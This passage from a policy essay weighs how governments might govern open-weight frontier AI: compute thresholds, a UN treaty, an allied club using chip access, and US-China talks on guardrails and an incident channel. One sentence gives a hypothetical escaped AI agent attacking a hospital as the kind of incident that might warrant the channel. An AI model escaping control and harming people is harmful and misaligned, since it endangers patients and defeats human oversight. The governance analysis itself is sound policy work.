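A larger flaw is that the proposed threshold could miss dangerous open-weight models. The binding rules would apply to systems trained with roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ computing operations that also show abilities "well beyond the prior state of the art". An open-weight model that matches a closed one from three months earlier might not meet the ability condition. But its release could do more damage than the closed model's, because nobody could withdraw it or keep its safeguards in place. The test for open-weight models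 should be whether they have a dangerous ability, even if other models had it first. Stauffacher does recommend regular reviews of the threshold, since developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing.

Stauffacher also argues that most countries won't accept limits on dangerous AI unless they get better access to useful AI in return. He cites a UN finding that 118 countries belong to none of the major international AI governance initiatives. Shared regional computing centres and funding for open models such as Switzerland's Apertus could give reluctant countries another reason to join. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty set a precedent by combining limits on weapons with a promise to share peaceful nuclear technology. Many poorer countries think the nuclear powers never fully kept that promise, so a similar promise about AI might persuade them only if the money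 came early.

### A treaty, a club or a bargain between two powers

Governments could try to include nearly every country from the start, begin with a group of allies, or rely on the United States and China to reach a deal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers versions of the first two, including an agency like the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, an agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a partnership of allies led by the United States. One aim is to assure governments that nobody is secretly training an unsafe frontier model.

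#### A treaty open to all

A general treaty would have the widest reach and the best claim to legitimacy, since countries with no AI companies would also have a say. Countries could negotiate it at the United Nations' existing Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN also has an independent scientific panel, which Stauffacher would ask to review the threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that many existing initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles, and reviews proposals for more concrete agreements.

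A treaty may not include the countries that matter most. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. That treaty can still limit the number of nuclear powers, because when one country builds a bomb, other countries don't automatically get one. A treaty on downloadable models would need more complete membership, because a capable developer in any country outside it could supply the whole world.

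#### A club of allies

Allies could move faster because they have similar goals, and an American-led club would control most of the world's AI computing power. It could fund safety research and share test results without its rivals' agreement. But a club without China couldn't stop Chinese companies from publishing the leading open-weight model.

The club could put pressure on countries outside it. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade with those that refused. Trade restrictions work less well for downloadable models, since a company can give a model away without selling anything in the club's markets. Chips are better for applying pressure because frontier developers need large numbers of them and few companies can make the most advanced ones. The club could offer chips to countries that test models before release and deny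 them to countries that don't. Chip distribution may therefore deserve more international attention than the lower or mixed rating from Dennis and colleagues implies.

#### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China could make a deal without waiting for more than 100 other governments, and it would include the home countries of nearly nine-tenths of notable models. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, while President Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails.

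At a summit in Washington that month, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) describes China's account, in which Xi said the countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. The main difference between the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) is that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese government uses "AI".

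The agreement on the channel left out details that would make it useful. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. An escaped agent's attack on a hospital might qualify, but a break-in at a statistics website might not, even if both had the same cause.

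The US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but didn't define it. Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China.

Each country therefore has something the other wants. China could restrict its companies' most dangerous open-weight models, and the United States could sell China more chips. But Roytburg reports that China is using open-source AI to win support in other countries, so restrictions would reduce its influence as well as its business. The United States would worry that extra chips would help China build more capable models, including military ones.

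A smaller agreement looks more realistic. Each country could require its companies to test their most capable models for a few extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons, before publishing them for download. Anyone can see that a model has been published, but it is harder to check that it was tested honestly. Testers in another country could repeat the tests on the published model and expose a false result. That would be too late to stop the first release, but a country caught cheating could lose access to chips or have its warnings ignored.

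Such a deal would also become less effective as more countries learned to build capable models. If the best developer in a third country were a year behind, the United States and China could keep a dangerous ability out of downloadable models for about a year. They would have to use that time to prepare defences and bring the third country into the agreement.
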